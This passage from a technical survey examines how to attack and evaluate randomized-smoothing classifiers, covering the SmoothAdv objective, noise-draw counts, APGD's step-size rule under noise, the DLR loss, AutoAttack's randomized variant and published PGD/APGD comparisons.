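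Salman and colleagues describe a way to narrow this gap, which is to multiply the network's scores by a constant β before turning them into probabilities. Setting β = 1 gives SmoothAdv. As β grows, each probability moves towards 0 or 1, so the average approaches the share of votes. With two classes, β = 2 squares the odds. In the example above, 0.4 becomes 0.31 and 0.55 becomes 0.60, so the averages become 0.31 for the perturbation that succeeds and 0.40 for the one that fails, which is the right order. A high β also makes the search harder, because only copies very close to the boundary have a noticeable gradient. In the limit, the gradient vanishes almost everywhere, as it does for the vote count itself. Salman and colleagues leave open whether a larger β makes the attack stronger in practice.

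### The SmoothAdv attack step by step

SmoothAdv is an objective, and the attacker still needs a method to maximize it. With PGD, a budget of r and T steps, the attack on an image x runs as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors from N(0, σ²I), with the same σ as the defence, and start at x.
2. Add each noise vector to the current image, run the m noisy copies through the base network, and average their probabilities for the true class.
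3. Compute the gradient of minus the logarithm of this average with respect to the image.
4. Move a distance of 2r/T in the direction of the gradient, and project the result back into the ball of radius r.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are complete, then pass the final image to PREDICT, which draws its own noise.

Salman and colleagues call the gradient in step 3 a plug-in estimator because it replaces the expectation in the formula with a sample average. The estimator is biased, since the logarithm of a sample average is not, on average, the logarithm of the true mean, but it converges to the true gradient as m grows. The bias from the logarithm does not affect PGD with normalized steps. The gradient of −log p̄, where p̄ is the sample average, equals −∇p̄/p̄, so the logarithm changes only the gradient's length, which normalizing discards. The remaining error is the sampling error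 in ∇p̄.

The step size of 2r/T scales with the budget r, so the T steps can always add up to the full width of the ball. Cohen and colleagues kept η at 0.1 for every image, which equals 2r/T for 20 steps and a budget of 1.0. For an image with a certified radius of 0.1 and a budget of 0.15, a step of 0.1 is coarse because it covers two thirds of the budget.

Step 4 can also use attacks other than PGD. Salman and colleagues used the SmoothAdv gradient in DDN (decoupled direction and norm), an attack that looks for the closest adversarial example instead of the highest loss within a given ball. A fair comparison of PGD with APGD requires changing the optimizer while keeping the objective, the noise level and the number of draws fixed. Authors use the label "EOT" for both averaged losses and averaged predictions, so the label alone doesn't identify the objective used in a paper.

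Noise averaging suits smoothed classifiers better than it suits many other randomized defences. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) criticizes EOT for following the gradient of an averaged system when many randomized defences process each image only once, with a single random draw. In its experiments, the EOT gradient had a mean correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient of the pass that the defence made. A smoothed classifier also averages at test time, so the attack matches its target much better, though less closely if PREDICT uses only a few votes.

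### How many noise draws the attack needs

Salman and colleagues tested how the number of noise draws, m, affects the strength of SmoothAdv. They ran 20 steps of SmoothAdv with PGD on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, with m = 1, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128. At each perturbation budget, they plotted the highest empirical robust accuracy among classifiers with σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. With a single draw, SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier, which ignores the noise. It grew stronger as m rose, narrowing the gap between empirical and certified accuracy. They saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128 draws.

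A poorly configured SmoothAdv attack can be weaker than an unadapted attack. With one noise draw, SmoothAdv amounts to PGD on the base network at a single noisy image, so it finds a perturbation that works with that particular noise but may not work with any other.

The arithmetic in *DIGN* (2026), a paper on another noise-based defence, helps explain this. Let μ be the true average gradient, and let V be the expected squared distance from μ to the gradient from a single noise draw. If the attacker averages the gradients from K independent draws at a fixed image, the expected squared error falls to V/K. The inner product of the gradients from two different draws is ‖μ‖² on average, while that of a draw's gradient with itself is ‖μ‖² + V.

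Suppose, purely for illustration, that V is 100 times ‖μ‖². A small step along the gradient from one draw then raises the loss on that draw, on average, 101 times as much as on a new draw. The attacker would see a large gain, most of which would disappear once PREDICT drew its own noise. An image has thousands of pixel values, so the error in the estimated gradient is nearly perpendicular to μ. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and μ is then about 1/√(1 + 100/K):

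| Noise draws K | Approximate cosine with the true gradient |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |

Since every step has the same length, the cosine is roughly the share of each step that goes in the useful direction. The rest uses up the ℓ2 budget on random changes. Going from 1 draw to 128 makes a very large difference here, while going from 128 to 1,000 takes almost eight times as much computation for a modest gain. The actual value of V for a given network could be quite different, but these diminishing returns would fit the levelling off that Salman and colleagues saw.

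PGD on the base classifier has no sampling error because it computes an exact gradient at an image without noise. This gradient is for the wrong classifier, but the two classifiers may not differ much if σ is small. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) makes this argument for a detector of unfamiliar images that uses smoothing with σ = 0.1. It claims that EOT has no advantage over standard PGD until σ reaches about 0.5, because EOT relies on high-variance estimates. In its test, an EOT attack with five samples was weaker than PGD on the unsmoothed detector. The area under the ROC curve for separating familiar from unfamiliar images was about 3 points higher under EOT. With only five samples, the test cannot show whether the low noise level or the small sample made EOT weak. The results of Salman and colleagues suggest that the small sample was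 at least part of the reason.

The figure of 128 draws is not a general rule either. *DRIFT* (2025) attacked a different stochastic defence with ℓ∞ PGD, using 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 draws to 20 lowered robust accuracy by about 6 points at a budget of 1/255, but by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. Going from 10 to 20 still lowered it by more than 6 points at 8/255, compared with about 1 point at 1/255. So the number of draws an attack needs can depend on the budget, and an attack tested at a small budget may appear to have converged when it has not. For smoothed classifiers, the noise level and image size presumably matter too. It is unclear whether the 128 draws from CIFAR-10 are enough for ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues used 1,000.

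The number of draws in the attack is separate from the number of votes in PREDICT, and reported accuracy falls with more draws but rises with more votes. When Salman and colleagues held the attack at 128 draws and increased the votes, empirical robust accuracy rose because PREDICT abstained less often. They used 100,000 votes by default.

### Reusing the same draws

Cohen and colleagues draw new noise at every step. Salman and colleagues draw m noise vectors once per image and reuse them at every step. Their intuition is that reuse helps to stabilize the attack.

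With fixed draws, the attack climbs a fixed function of the image,

−log((1/m) Σ F_y(x′ + ε_i)),

and running it twice from the same starting point gives the same result. If the loss goes up between two steps, the new image really is worse for the classifier on those m draws. With fresh draws, the loss can go up or down merely because the noise has changed, even if the image has not moved. Ordinary PGD with a fixed step size never compares losses between steps, so it can tolerate this. APGD does compare them, in order to set its step size.

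Reusing noise vectors risks overfitting, because the attack can exploit peculiarities of its m vectors. The errors in its gradient also no longer average out over the steps, since they are much the same each time, whereas the errors from fresh draws vary and partly cancel. Over 20 steps, an attack with 128 fresh draws per step uses 2,560 noise vectors but takes the same amount of compute as an attack that reuses 128. The V/K formula from *DIGN* also assumes fresh draws at a fixed image. With reuse, the image depends on the draws after the first step, so the formula no longer applies exactly.

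Overfitting weakens the attack, so the reported accuracy is too high. It does not produce false successes, because PREDICT scores the final image on its own noise. An evaluator can detect overfitting by computing the loss of the final image on a new set of draws. If the loss is much lower there than on the draws used in the attack, m is too small.

### Why the gradient-free estimator is weak

Salman and colleagues also tried a way to attack g without computing any gradients of the network. It uses Stein's lemma, a classical result about Gaussian variables, which here gives

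∇E[F_y(x′ + ε)] = E[(ε/σ²) · F_y(x′ + ε)].

Moving the image shifts the whole noise distribution, so the attacker can differentiate the density of that distribution instead of the network. To estimate the gradient, the attacker multiplies each noise vector by the probability that the network assigns to the true class on that noisy copy, averages the results and divides by σ². The estimate points towards noise that raises the true class's probability, so the attacker moves the image in the opposite direction.

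The estimate is unbiased, and it saves time and memory because it needs only forward passes through the network. It also remains valid if F_y is a hard vote of 0 or 1, so the attack could target the actual vote of g instead of a soft approximation. But Salman and colleagues found the attack quite weak at every number of draws they tried, and speculated that the variance of the estimate is too high.

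A rough calculation supports them. It assumes plain votes on CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 pixel values, and a true class with half the votes. A noise vector has a squared length of about 3,072σ², and only half of the vectors contribute, so the average squared length of one term is about 1,536/σ². The squared length of the true gradient is at most 1/(2πσ²), or about 0.16/σ², by the smoothness result in Salman and colleagues' proof of the certified radius. The variance V is therefore at least about 9,650 times ‖μ‖². Even if the gradient has its maximum length, 128 draws give an estimate whose cosine with it is only about 0.11. Reducing the error to the gradient's length would take nearly 10,000 draws per step on CIFAR-10 and about 470,000 on ImageNet, where an image has about 150,000 pixel values.

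The plug-in estimator needs far fewer draws because it gets more information from each one. It backpropagates through the network on each noisy copy, which gives the derivative of the probability with respect to every pixel value. An estimator that uses only forward passes gets a single number per draw and has to infer thousands of derivatives from how that number varies across random noise vectors.

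## Replacing PGD with APGD, and what noise does to it

An evaluator can replace PGD with APGD in the SmoothAdv attack. APGD sets its step size by checking whether the loss has gone up, and this check is exact on an ordinary network. On a smoothed classifier, however, the attack can only estimate the loss from noisy copies of the input, so the check can be wrong.

### The algorithm

Croce and Hein designed APGD to address the faults they found in PGD's fixed step size. A fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, and the result depends heavily on the step size chosen. PGD also takes the same steps whether it has 25 iterations or 1,000. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and those steps did not give better results. Because PGD does not use the loss values, it cannot adjust its steps when progress stops.

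APGD begins with large steps that explore the whole ball and shortens them when progress stalls. Let g_k be the gradient at the current image x_k, rescaled to length one, and let r be the budget. (Croce and Hein write ε for the budget, but here ε is the noise.) One iteration is

u = Proj_B(x_k + η · g_k)

x_{k+1} = Proj_B(x_k + 0.75(u − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1})).

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, a form of momentum.

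The step size η starts at 2r, the diameter of the ball. A step that long reaches the surface from anywhere inside, so early on the attack jumps between distant points. At certain iterations, the checkpoints, APGD halves η if either of these conditions holds:

1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint.
2. APGD did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

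After halving the step size, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far, because a search with shorter steps should start near the best known point.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is shorter than the previous one by 3% of the total, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The user chooses only the number of iterations. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still states the algorithm in this form.

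The schedule suits long runs better than short ones. Torchattacks, a library of attacks with its own version of APGD, rounds the intervals between checkpoints down to whole iterations. For the 20 steps that Salman and colleagues used, this puts checkpoints at iterations 4, 7 and 9, then at every iteration from 10 onwards. The formula in the paper gives 5, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 19 and 20. When every iteration is a checkpoint, a single failure to raise the loss halves the step size, so replacing 20 steps of PGD with 20 steps of APGD could weaken the attack for reasons unrelated to noise.

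### Cross-entropy and the DLR loss

Croce and Hein also blamed the cross-entropy loss. Write s_c for the network's score for class c before it turns the scores into probabilities (these scores are also called logits). For the true class y,

cross-entropy = −s_y + log Σ_c exp(s_c).

Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves the prediction unchanged but pushes the top probability towards 1, where the gradient of this loss is almost zero. In single-precision arithmetic, the gradient becomes exactly zero once the true class's score exceeds the others by a little over 100. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if an adversarial example is very close.

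Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack made PGD much more effective. An adaptive step size did not fix the problem. With cross-entropy, APGD only reduced accuracy from 81.30% to 78.94%.

Their replacement is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(s_y − max_{c≠y} s_c) / (s_(1) − s_(3)),

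where s_(1) and s_(3) are the largest and third-largest scores. The numerator is the true class's lead over its best rival, and the denominator cancels the scale. If the true class scores 10 and the others 8 and 2, DLR is −2/8 = −0.25. With scores of 100, 80 and 20 it is still −0.25, while cross-entropy drops from 0.13 to about 0.000000002. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is correct and becomes positive when it errs.

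A targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class t. It replaces the lead over the best rival with s_y − s_t, and s_(3) in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest scores. On the defence with vanishing gradients, targeted DLR reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

### APGD against PGD on networks without noise

In 2020, Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 deterministic models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of r/10, r/4 and 2r, and gave every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models. The best single PGD setting, momentum with a step size of r/4, reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, while APGD reduced it to 54.00%.

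APGD's average gain over PGD was a modest 0.84 points, and on most models the gain was only a few tenths of a point. APGD did worse than PGD mainly on defences that mask gradients. There, PGD with the very large step size of 2r worked best, perhaps because it amounts to a random search partly guided by the gradient. On one of these defences, robust accuracy was 62.52% under PGD and 69.36% under APGD.

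Changing the loss mattered more. Average robust accuracy under APGD fell from 54.00% with cross-entropy to 48.53% with DLR, though a few models account for most of this drop. One model's robust accuracy was 85.58% with cross-entropy and under 1% with DLR, which alone lowers the average by about 2 points.

Smoothing certifies ℓ2 distances, so the ℓ2 results are more relevant here. There were only six models, five for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5 and one for ImageNet with a budget of 3. These are the robust accuracies in percent, with "best PGD" meaning the best of the six versions for that model:

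| Model (clean accuracy) | Best PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | Best PGD, DLR | APGD, DLR | APGD, targeted DLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (91.08) | 74.60 | 74.65 | 74.99 | 74.94 | 72.91 |
| CIFAR-10 (90.83) | 69.58 | 69.60 | 70.17 | 70.20 | 69.24 |
| CIFAR-10 (89.05) | 66.58 | 66.57 | 67.02 | 67.02 | 66.44 |
| CIFAR-10 (88.67) | 68.55 | 68.53 | 68.94 | 68.95 | 67.68 |
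| CIFAR-10 (88.02) | 66.21 | 66.19 | 66.54 | 66.53 | 66.09 |
| ImageNet (55.3) | 31.5 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 28.3 |

APGD and the best PGD never differed by more than 0.05 points, or five images in 10,000. PGD's step size also made little difference. With cross-entropy, the worst of the six PGD versions came within 0.2 points of APGD on every CIFAR-10 model and within 0.4 on ImageNet.

Targeting nine wrong classes in turn had a larger effect. Compared with APGD on cross-entropy, it lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.2 points on ImageNet. Some of this drop may occur because nine targeted runs use more computation than five restarts.

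These networks were trained for ℓ2 robustness and had no random component. If smoothed classifiers behave like them, replacing PGD with APGD should barely change reported robustness. Any larger difference would have to come from the noise or from another change made at the same time.

### AutoAttack and its version for randomized defences

The standard version of AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

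- APGD on cross-entropy, without restarts
- APGD on targeted DLR, with nine target classes
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, also with nine target classes
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries

The first three attacks run for 100 iterations each. *Less is more* points out that researchers had not studied in detail how much AutoAttack's results depend on its combination of attacks, random starting points and noise averaging.

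For randomized defences, Croce and Hein dropped FAB from AutoAttack because its examples lie on or next to the decision boundary, where a little randomness can make the defence classify them correctly. They made both APGD attacks untargeted and had them follow the average of 20 gradients computed at the same image. Square Attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations and accepted a change only if it improved the attack's loss on average over 20 passes. They then classified every adversarial example five times and, for each image, kept the one that the defence misclassified most often.

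In the released code, the "rand" version runs only the two untargeted APGD attacks, with 20 noise draws and no restarts. It also classifies each adversarial example only once, so one wrong answer counts as a success. Later attacks then skip that image, and a weak example may be the final result. In *AutoAttackFix*, Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the single check with 20 and kept the example on which the model was least accurate. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), the paper behind this patch, the change lowered measured accuracy by up to 10 points on defences that clean images with a diffusion model.

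The single check is a serious problem for smoothing if the evaluator gives AutoAttack the base network with one noise draw per pass, because each check is then a single vote. Torchattacks classifies the clean image once and skips the attack if the answer is wrong. If 90% of an image's noisy copies get the correct class, it would skip that image one time in ten. PREDICT would then probably classify the unattacked image correctly, and the image would count as robust. If the attack does run, APGD checks one vote per iteration and returns the last image that got a wrong vote. Even if the attack made no progress, it would almost certainly get at least one wrong vote in 100 iterations and report a success. An evaluator therefore needs to score the final images with PREDICT and ignore the attack's reported success rate.

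### How noise affects the step-size rule

This argument is based on the algorithm and simplifying assumptions, not on an experiment. Suppose the attack draws fresh noise at every iteration and has reached a plateau, where the true loss is the same at every step. The measured loss still rises and falls at random, so each comparison has a one-half chance of showing a rise, well short of the 75% that APGD requires.

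At the first checkpoint, APGD would need at least 17 rises out of 22 to keep its step size. The average is 11, and the chance of 17 or more is below one in 10,000. This is far lower than the chance of 17 or more heads in 22 coin tosses, because an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one. The chance is somewhat higher for the shortest intervals, where APGD needs at least five rises out of six, which has a probability of 121/5,040, or about 2.4%. In more than nine out of ten full runs on a plateau, APGD would halve its step size at all eight checkpoints.

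On a true plateau shorter steps may be the right response anyway. The more worrying case is an attack that is making steady progress which the noise hides. Suppose the true loss rises by d at every iteration, and each measurement has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation τ. The chance that a comparison shows a rise is Φ(d/(τ√2)), which reaches 75% only when d is about 0.95τ. Averaging the loss over m draws divides τ by √m:

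| Noise draws averaged in the loss | Rise per iteration needed for 75% |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95τ |
| 20 | 0.21τ |
| 128 | 0.08τ |
| 1,000 | 0.03τ |

With one draw, the loss has to rise by about 21τ over the first 22 iterations for APGD to have a 50% chance of keeping its step size. If the loss rises more slowly, APGD usually halves the step size, even when the rise is steady.

Torchattacks' APGD, which follows AutoAttack's code, averages the gradient over all the draws but passes only the last draw's loss to the step-size rule. At least in this implementation, AutoAttack's 20 draws therefore do not put the attack in the second row of the table. Raising the number of draws from 20 to 1,000 would give a much better direction but leave the step-size decisions as noisy as before.

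The same noise affects which point APGD picks as best. Among 100 measurements with the same true loss, the highest is on average about 2.5τ above that loss. This selection effect is also why CERTIFY must take a fresh sample after guessing the top class. When APGD halves its step and returns to its "best" image, it may be choosing an image whose loss was overestimated and discarding real progress. If one image has a true loss τ/2 higher than another, a single measurement of each ranks them wrongly 36% of the time.

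Cross-entropy on a single noisy copy is also far from Gaussian. Suppose 2% of noisy copies have a loss near 6 and the rest have a loss below 0.1. The chance that at least one of the first 22 measurements is near 6 is 36%. Later images could hardly beat that loss without similar luck, so the attack would return to the same arbitrary image every time it halved the step size.

It is hard to say how much this weakens the attack. An APGD run that halves its step size at every checkpoint is PGD with momentum and a preset schedule of shrinking steps, which is a standard way to handle noisy gradients. The steps after the second checkpoint still add up to about 13 times the budget, so the attack can cross the ball several times. The schedule could also help, because a step of 2r along a noisy gradient is mostly a jump in a random direction. The attack gets weaker when it returns to the wrong image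 or shortens steps that were still working.

APGD's momentum does little to smooth out the noise. If the step size is constant and the errors are independent, carrying over a quarter of the previous move only reduces the variance of the steps to about 60% of what it would be without momentum. Carrying over 90% would reduce it to about 5%.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked a defence that applies random transformations to each image. Their best attack left 51% accuracy without momentum and 6% with an optimizer that combines several momentum terms. The defence and the ℓ∞ budget differed from those in smoothing, but the result suggests that the optimizer can matter much more when gradients are noisy than it did in the deterministic ℓ2 tests.

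### Fixed draws, more draws and re-scoring

The simplest remedy is to reuse the same noise vectors throughout the attack, as Salman and colleagues do, which makes APGD's comparisons exact.

APGD is probably more prone than PGD to overfitting those draws, though. It increases the sampled loss more persistently and keeps the image with the highest loss, whereas PGD returns its last image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports that one purification defence kept 47.27% accuracy against an attacker who averaged over random noise, but only 16.80% against one who knew the exact noise the defence would use. This gain from fitting the noise is an extreme case, since the defence classifies each image from a single run, and averaging over many fixed draws leaves much less to exploit.

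Using more draws reduces both problems, with diminishing returns, provided the draws enter the loss as well as the gradient.

Re-scoring takes less compute because it needs only forward passes. The evaluator can save several of the images with the highest measured loss, score each on a few thousand fresh noise draws and keep the one that scores highest. The same check before each restart would stop APGD from returning to an image whose measured loss was high only because of the noise drawn.

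One could also combine these ideas by keeping the draws fixed between checkpoints, renewing them at each checkpoint and measuring the best image again on the new set. Every comparison within an interval would then use the same noise, and no set of draws would last for more than 22 of the 100 iterations. This seems sensible, but it would have to be tested against keeping the draws fixed throughout.

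### Where to average

The evaluator also has to choose what to give APGD as the network's output. Hard vote counts are unsuitable because they have no useful gradient. In Torchattacks, APGD starts from a random point on the surface of the ball and adds a multiple of the gradient. If the gradient is zero, it never leaves that point, so 100 iterations test only one random perturbation and the resulting accuracy would be misleadingly high.

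The remaining choice is whether to average the losses, the probabilities or the scores. AutoAttack's "rand" version averages gradients of the loss, so running it on the base network with added noise maximizes the averaged loss. This is the objective Salman and colleagues set out to correct. Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, define EOT as an average of the classifier's output.

Sitawarin and colleagues compared all three on the same defence, which Salman and colleagues had not done. The defence averages probabilities over 20 transformed copies of an image. These are the accuracies in percent that PGD left on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

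| What the attack averages | 50 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 10 draws | 800 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 20 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losses | 82.3 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 76.1 |
| Probabilities | 82.4 | 71.1 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Scores, with a margin loss | 80.7 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 62.5 |

Averaging losses and averaging probabilities gave the same result after 50 steps, but after 800 steps averaging probabilities was 6.6 points stronger. Doubling the number of draws helped the attack on averaged probabilities but not the one on averaged losses. This would be expected if the averaged loss is the wrong target, since more draws would only estimate it more precisely. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also found that PGD on the expected loss overestimates the robustness of defences that pick one of several networks at random.

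More surprisingly, averaging scores gave the strongest attack, although the defence itself averages probabilities. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to gradients that vary less between draws and do not vanish when the network is confident. The result may not carry over to smoothing, because an average score can disagree with the vote. Suppose there are two classes and the true class leads by −1, −1 and 10 on three noisy copies. Its average lead is 2.7, but it loses the vote two to one. An attack on average scores would keep changing this image even though it is already misclassified. How often this happens depends on how much the leads vary across noisy copies.

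To run APGD on the SmoothAdv objective, the evaluator can wrap the base network in a function that averages the class probabilities over m noisy copies of the input and returns the logarithms of the averages as scores. The averaged probabilities p̄_c sum to one, so cross-entropy on these scores is exactly −log p̄_y, the SmoothAdv loss. Because the averaging happens inside the function, APGD also uses the averaged loss for its step-size decisions. Returning the averages without the logarithm would be a mistake, because cross-entropy would then apply a softmax to values that are already probabilities.

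DLR loses its main advantage, independence of scale, in this setup because multiplying the base network's scores by 10 does not multiply log p̄_c by 10. DLR remains independent of scale if the attack averages scores, since the average grows by the same factor as the scores.

The loss of scale independence probably matters little for a base network with ordinary confidence levels. The choice of attack can change the result only on undecided images, where the votes are divided. With σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.5, the correct class gets less than about Φ(2), or 97.7%, of the votes on an undecided image. About three or more of 128 noisy copies should therefore get a wrong label, and some others should lie close enough to the boundary to provide a gradient. If the network is so overconfident that almost every copy gets a probability near 0 or 1, the gradient of the averaged probability also vanishes,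 and computing DLR from that average cannot restore it. The evaluator could then average the scores instead, or divide them by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

DLR's denominator may also make the loss noisier. If the third most likely class has an averaged probability of one in a million, the logarithm of that probability depends on a handful of draws. The margin log p̄_c − log p̄_y, for a chosen wrong class c, avoids this problem and is positive exactly when c has a higher averaged probability than the true class y. Running APGD on this margin for several wrong classes would keep the targeting, which the "rand" version leaves out and which brought the largest gains in the deterministic ℓ2 results.

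## What published comparisons show

No published experiment appears to run PGD and APGD on the same smoothed classifier with the same ℓ2 budget, objective and noise draws. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports tests of both attacks on two smoothing defences, but with ℓ∞ budgets and different losses. Other papers on smoothing tend to use PGD alone. More evidence exists for other randomized defences, especially DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model. On DiffPure, PGD with noise averaging has found more errors than AutoAttack.

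### Two smoothing defences under both attacks

Dhar and colleagues propose a defence called HyCAS and compare it with several others on medical images. Two of these, adaptive randomized smoothing (ARS) and dual randomized smoothing (DRS), extend the method of Cohen and colleagues. One set of results uses 20 iterations of PGD and another uses 20 iterations of APGD. These are the robust accuracies in percent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, next to those of an adversarially trained network without smoothing:

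| Images | ARS, PGD | ARS, APGD | DRS, PGD | DRS, APGD | No smoothing, PGD | No smoothing, APGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 77.2 | 75.1 | 76.2 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 74.7 |
| Tissue slides | 78.9 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 75.1 | 80.4 | 77.8 |
| Skin lesions | 56.2 | 53.9 | 55.3 | 53.4 | 58.3 | 56.1 |
| Retinas | 61.9 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 60.0 |

APGD reduced accuracy more than PGD in every case. Including the results at 16/255, the gap on the two smoothing defences ranged from 1.5 to 3.1 points and averaged 2.3. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a further 1.7 points on average.

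APGD's 2-point advantage on smoothed classifiers probably has little to do with smoothing, because its average advantage on the network without smoothing was 2.4 points. Part of the advantage may come from combining two attacks under the name "APGD", one on cross-entropy and one on targeted DLR, each with five random restarts. In the deterministic ℓ2 tests of Croce and Hein, targeting alone gave an advantage of up to 2.6 points.

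PGD may also have been badly tuned. Its stated step size is 20/255, but at a budget of 8/255 each pixel value can only move within a range 16/255 wide. Every step would push each pixel value to one end of its range, never to a value in between. The 20 may be a misprint, but if it is correct, the comparison is between APGD and a poor version of PGD.

Most of the differences are also smaller than the variation between runs. Over five random seeds, ARS and DRS have standard deviations of 2.4 to 4 points under these two attacks. But all 16 differences have the same sign, which would be unlikely if they were only noise. The HyCAS results add no evidence, because their PGD and APGD figures, including the standard deviations, are identical on all four datasets at both budgets. Presumably someone copied one set into the other table.

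In their evaluation setup, Dhar and colleagues don't give the number of noise draws for the attacks on ARS and DRS, so it is also unclear how strong either attack was on a smoothed classifier. Another of the paper's results suggests a weak attack. On CIFAR-10, plain randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 kept 57.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Croce and Hein tested 25 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit, and 24 of them had lower accuracy than this, though most were trained specifically to resist such attacks. Either Dhar and colleagues also used adversarial training for the smoothing baseline, or PGD missed many errors.

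The paper's certified accuracies also cannot serve as a lower limit for these results. The norms differ (ℓ2 versus ℓ∞), and the certified and attacked classifiers seem to differ too. On skin lesions, ARS has a certified accuracy of at least 86.9% at radius 0 for every noise level, but its clean accuracy in the attack results is 69.8%.

### Papers that test smoothing with PGD alone

Dhar and colleagues note that researchers rarely use APGD or AutoAttack to test smoothing methods that adapt at test time. When papers on smoothing report an attack, it is usually a version of PGD, and the versions differ considerably.

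*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) used 20 steps of SmoothAdv, with ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 2.00 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which alters images in advance to make them harder to attack, ran 20 steps of PGD from a random start, both once and with ten restarts. Its budgets were 0.5 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and 3.0 on ImageNet with σ = 1.0. For Cohen and colleagues' original classifiers, clean and certified accuracy differ by 35 points at the CIFAR-10 setting and 32 at the ImageNet setting, so a result from one kind of attack leaves considerable uncertainty about robustness.

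*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) compares a weaker attacker, who knows only the base classifier, with a stronger one, who also knows how the defence smooths its input. The weaker attack ran for 200 iterations and the stronger one for 500, so a difference in accuracy could come from the extra iterations, the extra knowledge or both.

The July 2026 paper *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* reports a PGD result that is far from a direct test of the smoothed classifier. The defence smooths a language model that classifies network traffic, and in this experiment it took a majority of 20 votes. The PGD examples were transferred from XGBoost, a decision-tree model. Its output is constant almost everywhere, so PGD needs an approximate gradient even on that model.

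The success rates suggest that the attack barely worked. On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, it fooled the smoothed classifier on 8.6% of the inputs that were classified correctly before the attack, at budgets of both 0.05 and 0.15. On the other dataset, HIKARI-2021, its success rate fell from 1.6% to zero when the budget tripled. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so a good attack should succeed at least as often with it.

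The paper compares certified accuracy with the attack's failure rate, which is 100% minus its success rate. At a budget of 0.05, the failure rate was 91.4% and certified accuracy was 67.5% on CIC-IDS-2018. On HIKARI-2021, they were 98.4% and 81.7%. The failure rates cover only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. Multiplying them by the smoothed classifier's reported accuracies, 79% and 88%, suggests that it still classified roughly 72% and 87% of all inputs correctly under attack.

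The certified figures also need correcting, because they are for an ℓ2 radius of 0.05, while the attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The attacker can change 14 features in one dataset and 25 in the other, so the ℓ2 distance can reach 0.187 and 0.25, respectively. Certified accuracy at those radii is 55% and 65%, so the corrected gaps are about 17 and 22 points. A stronger attack, whether PGD or APGD, would have to search that range directly on the smoothed classifier.

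### Random noise against fixed noise

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, used both PGD and APGD, but on different defences. To test whether randomness itself makes a defence robust, they built a deterministic version of each of three randomized defences by resetting the random seed before every prediction, so that the noise was always the same. They attacked both versions of each defence with the method from its original evaluation: Cohen and colleagues' PGD attack for smoothing, AutoAttack's APGD for DiffPure, and another implementation of PGD for a defence that refines noisy images with an energy-based model. The February 2023 preprint, including its appendices, does not test APGD on smoothing, so it does not compare the two attacks.

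On CIFAR-10, smoothing with random noise and smoothing with fixed noise had essentially the same accuracy under attack once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the image. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing's empirical robustness comes from combining several predictions near the image rather than from unpredictable noise. The energy-based defence also behaved almost identically with random and fixed noise.

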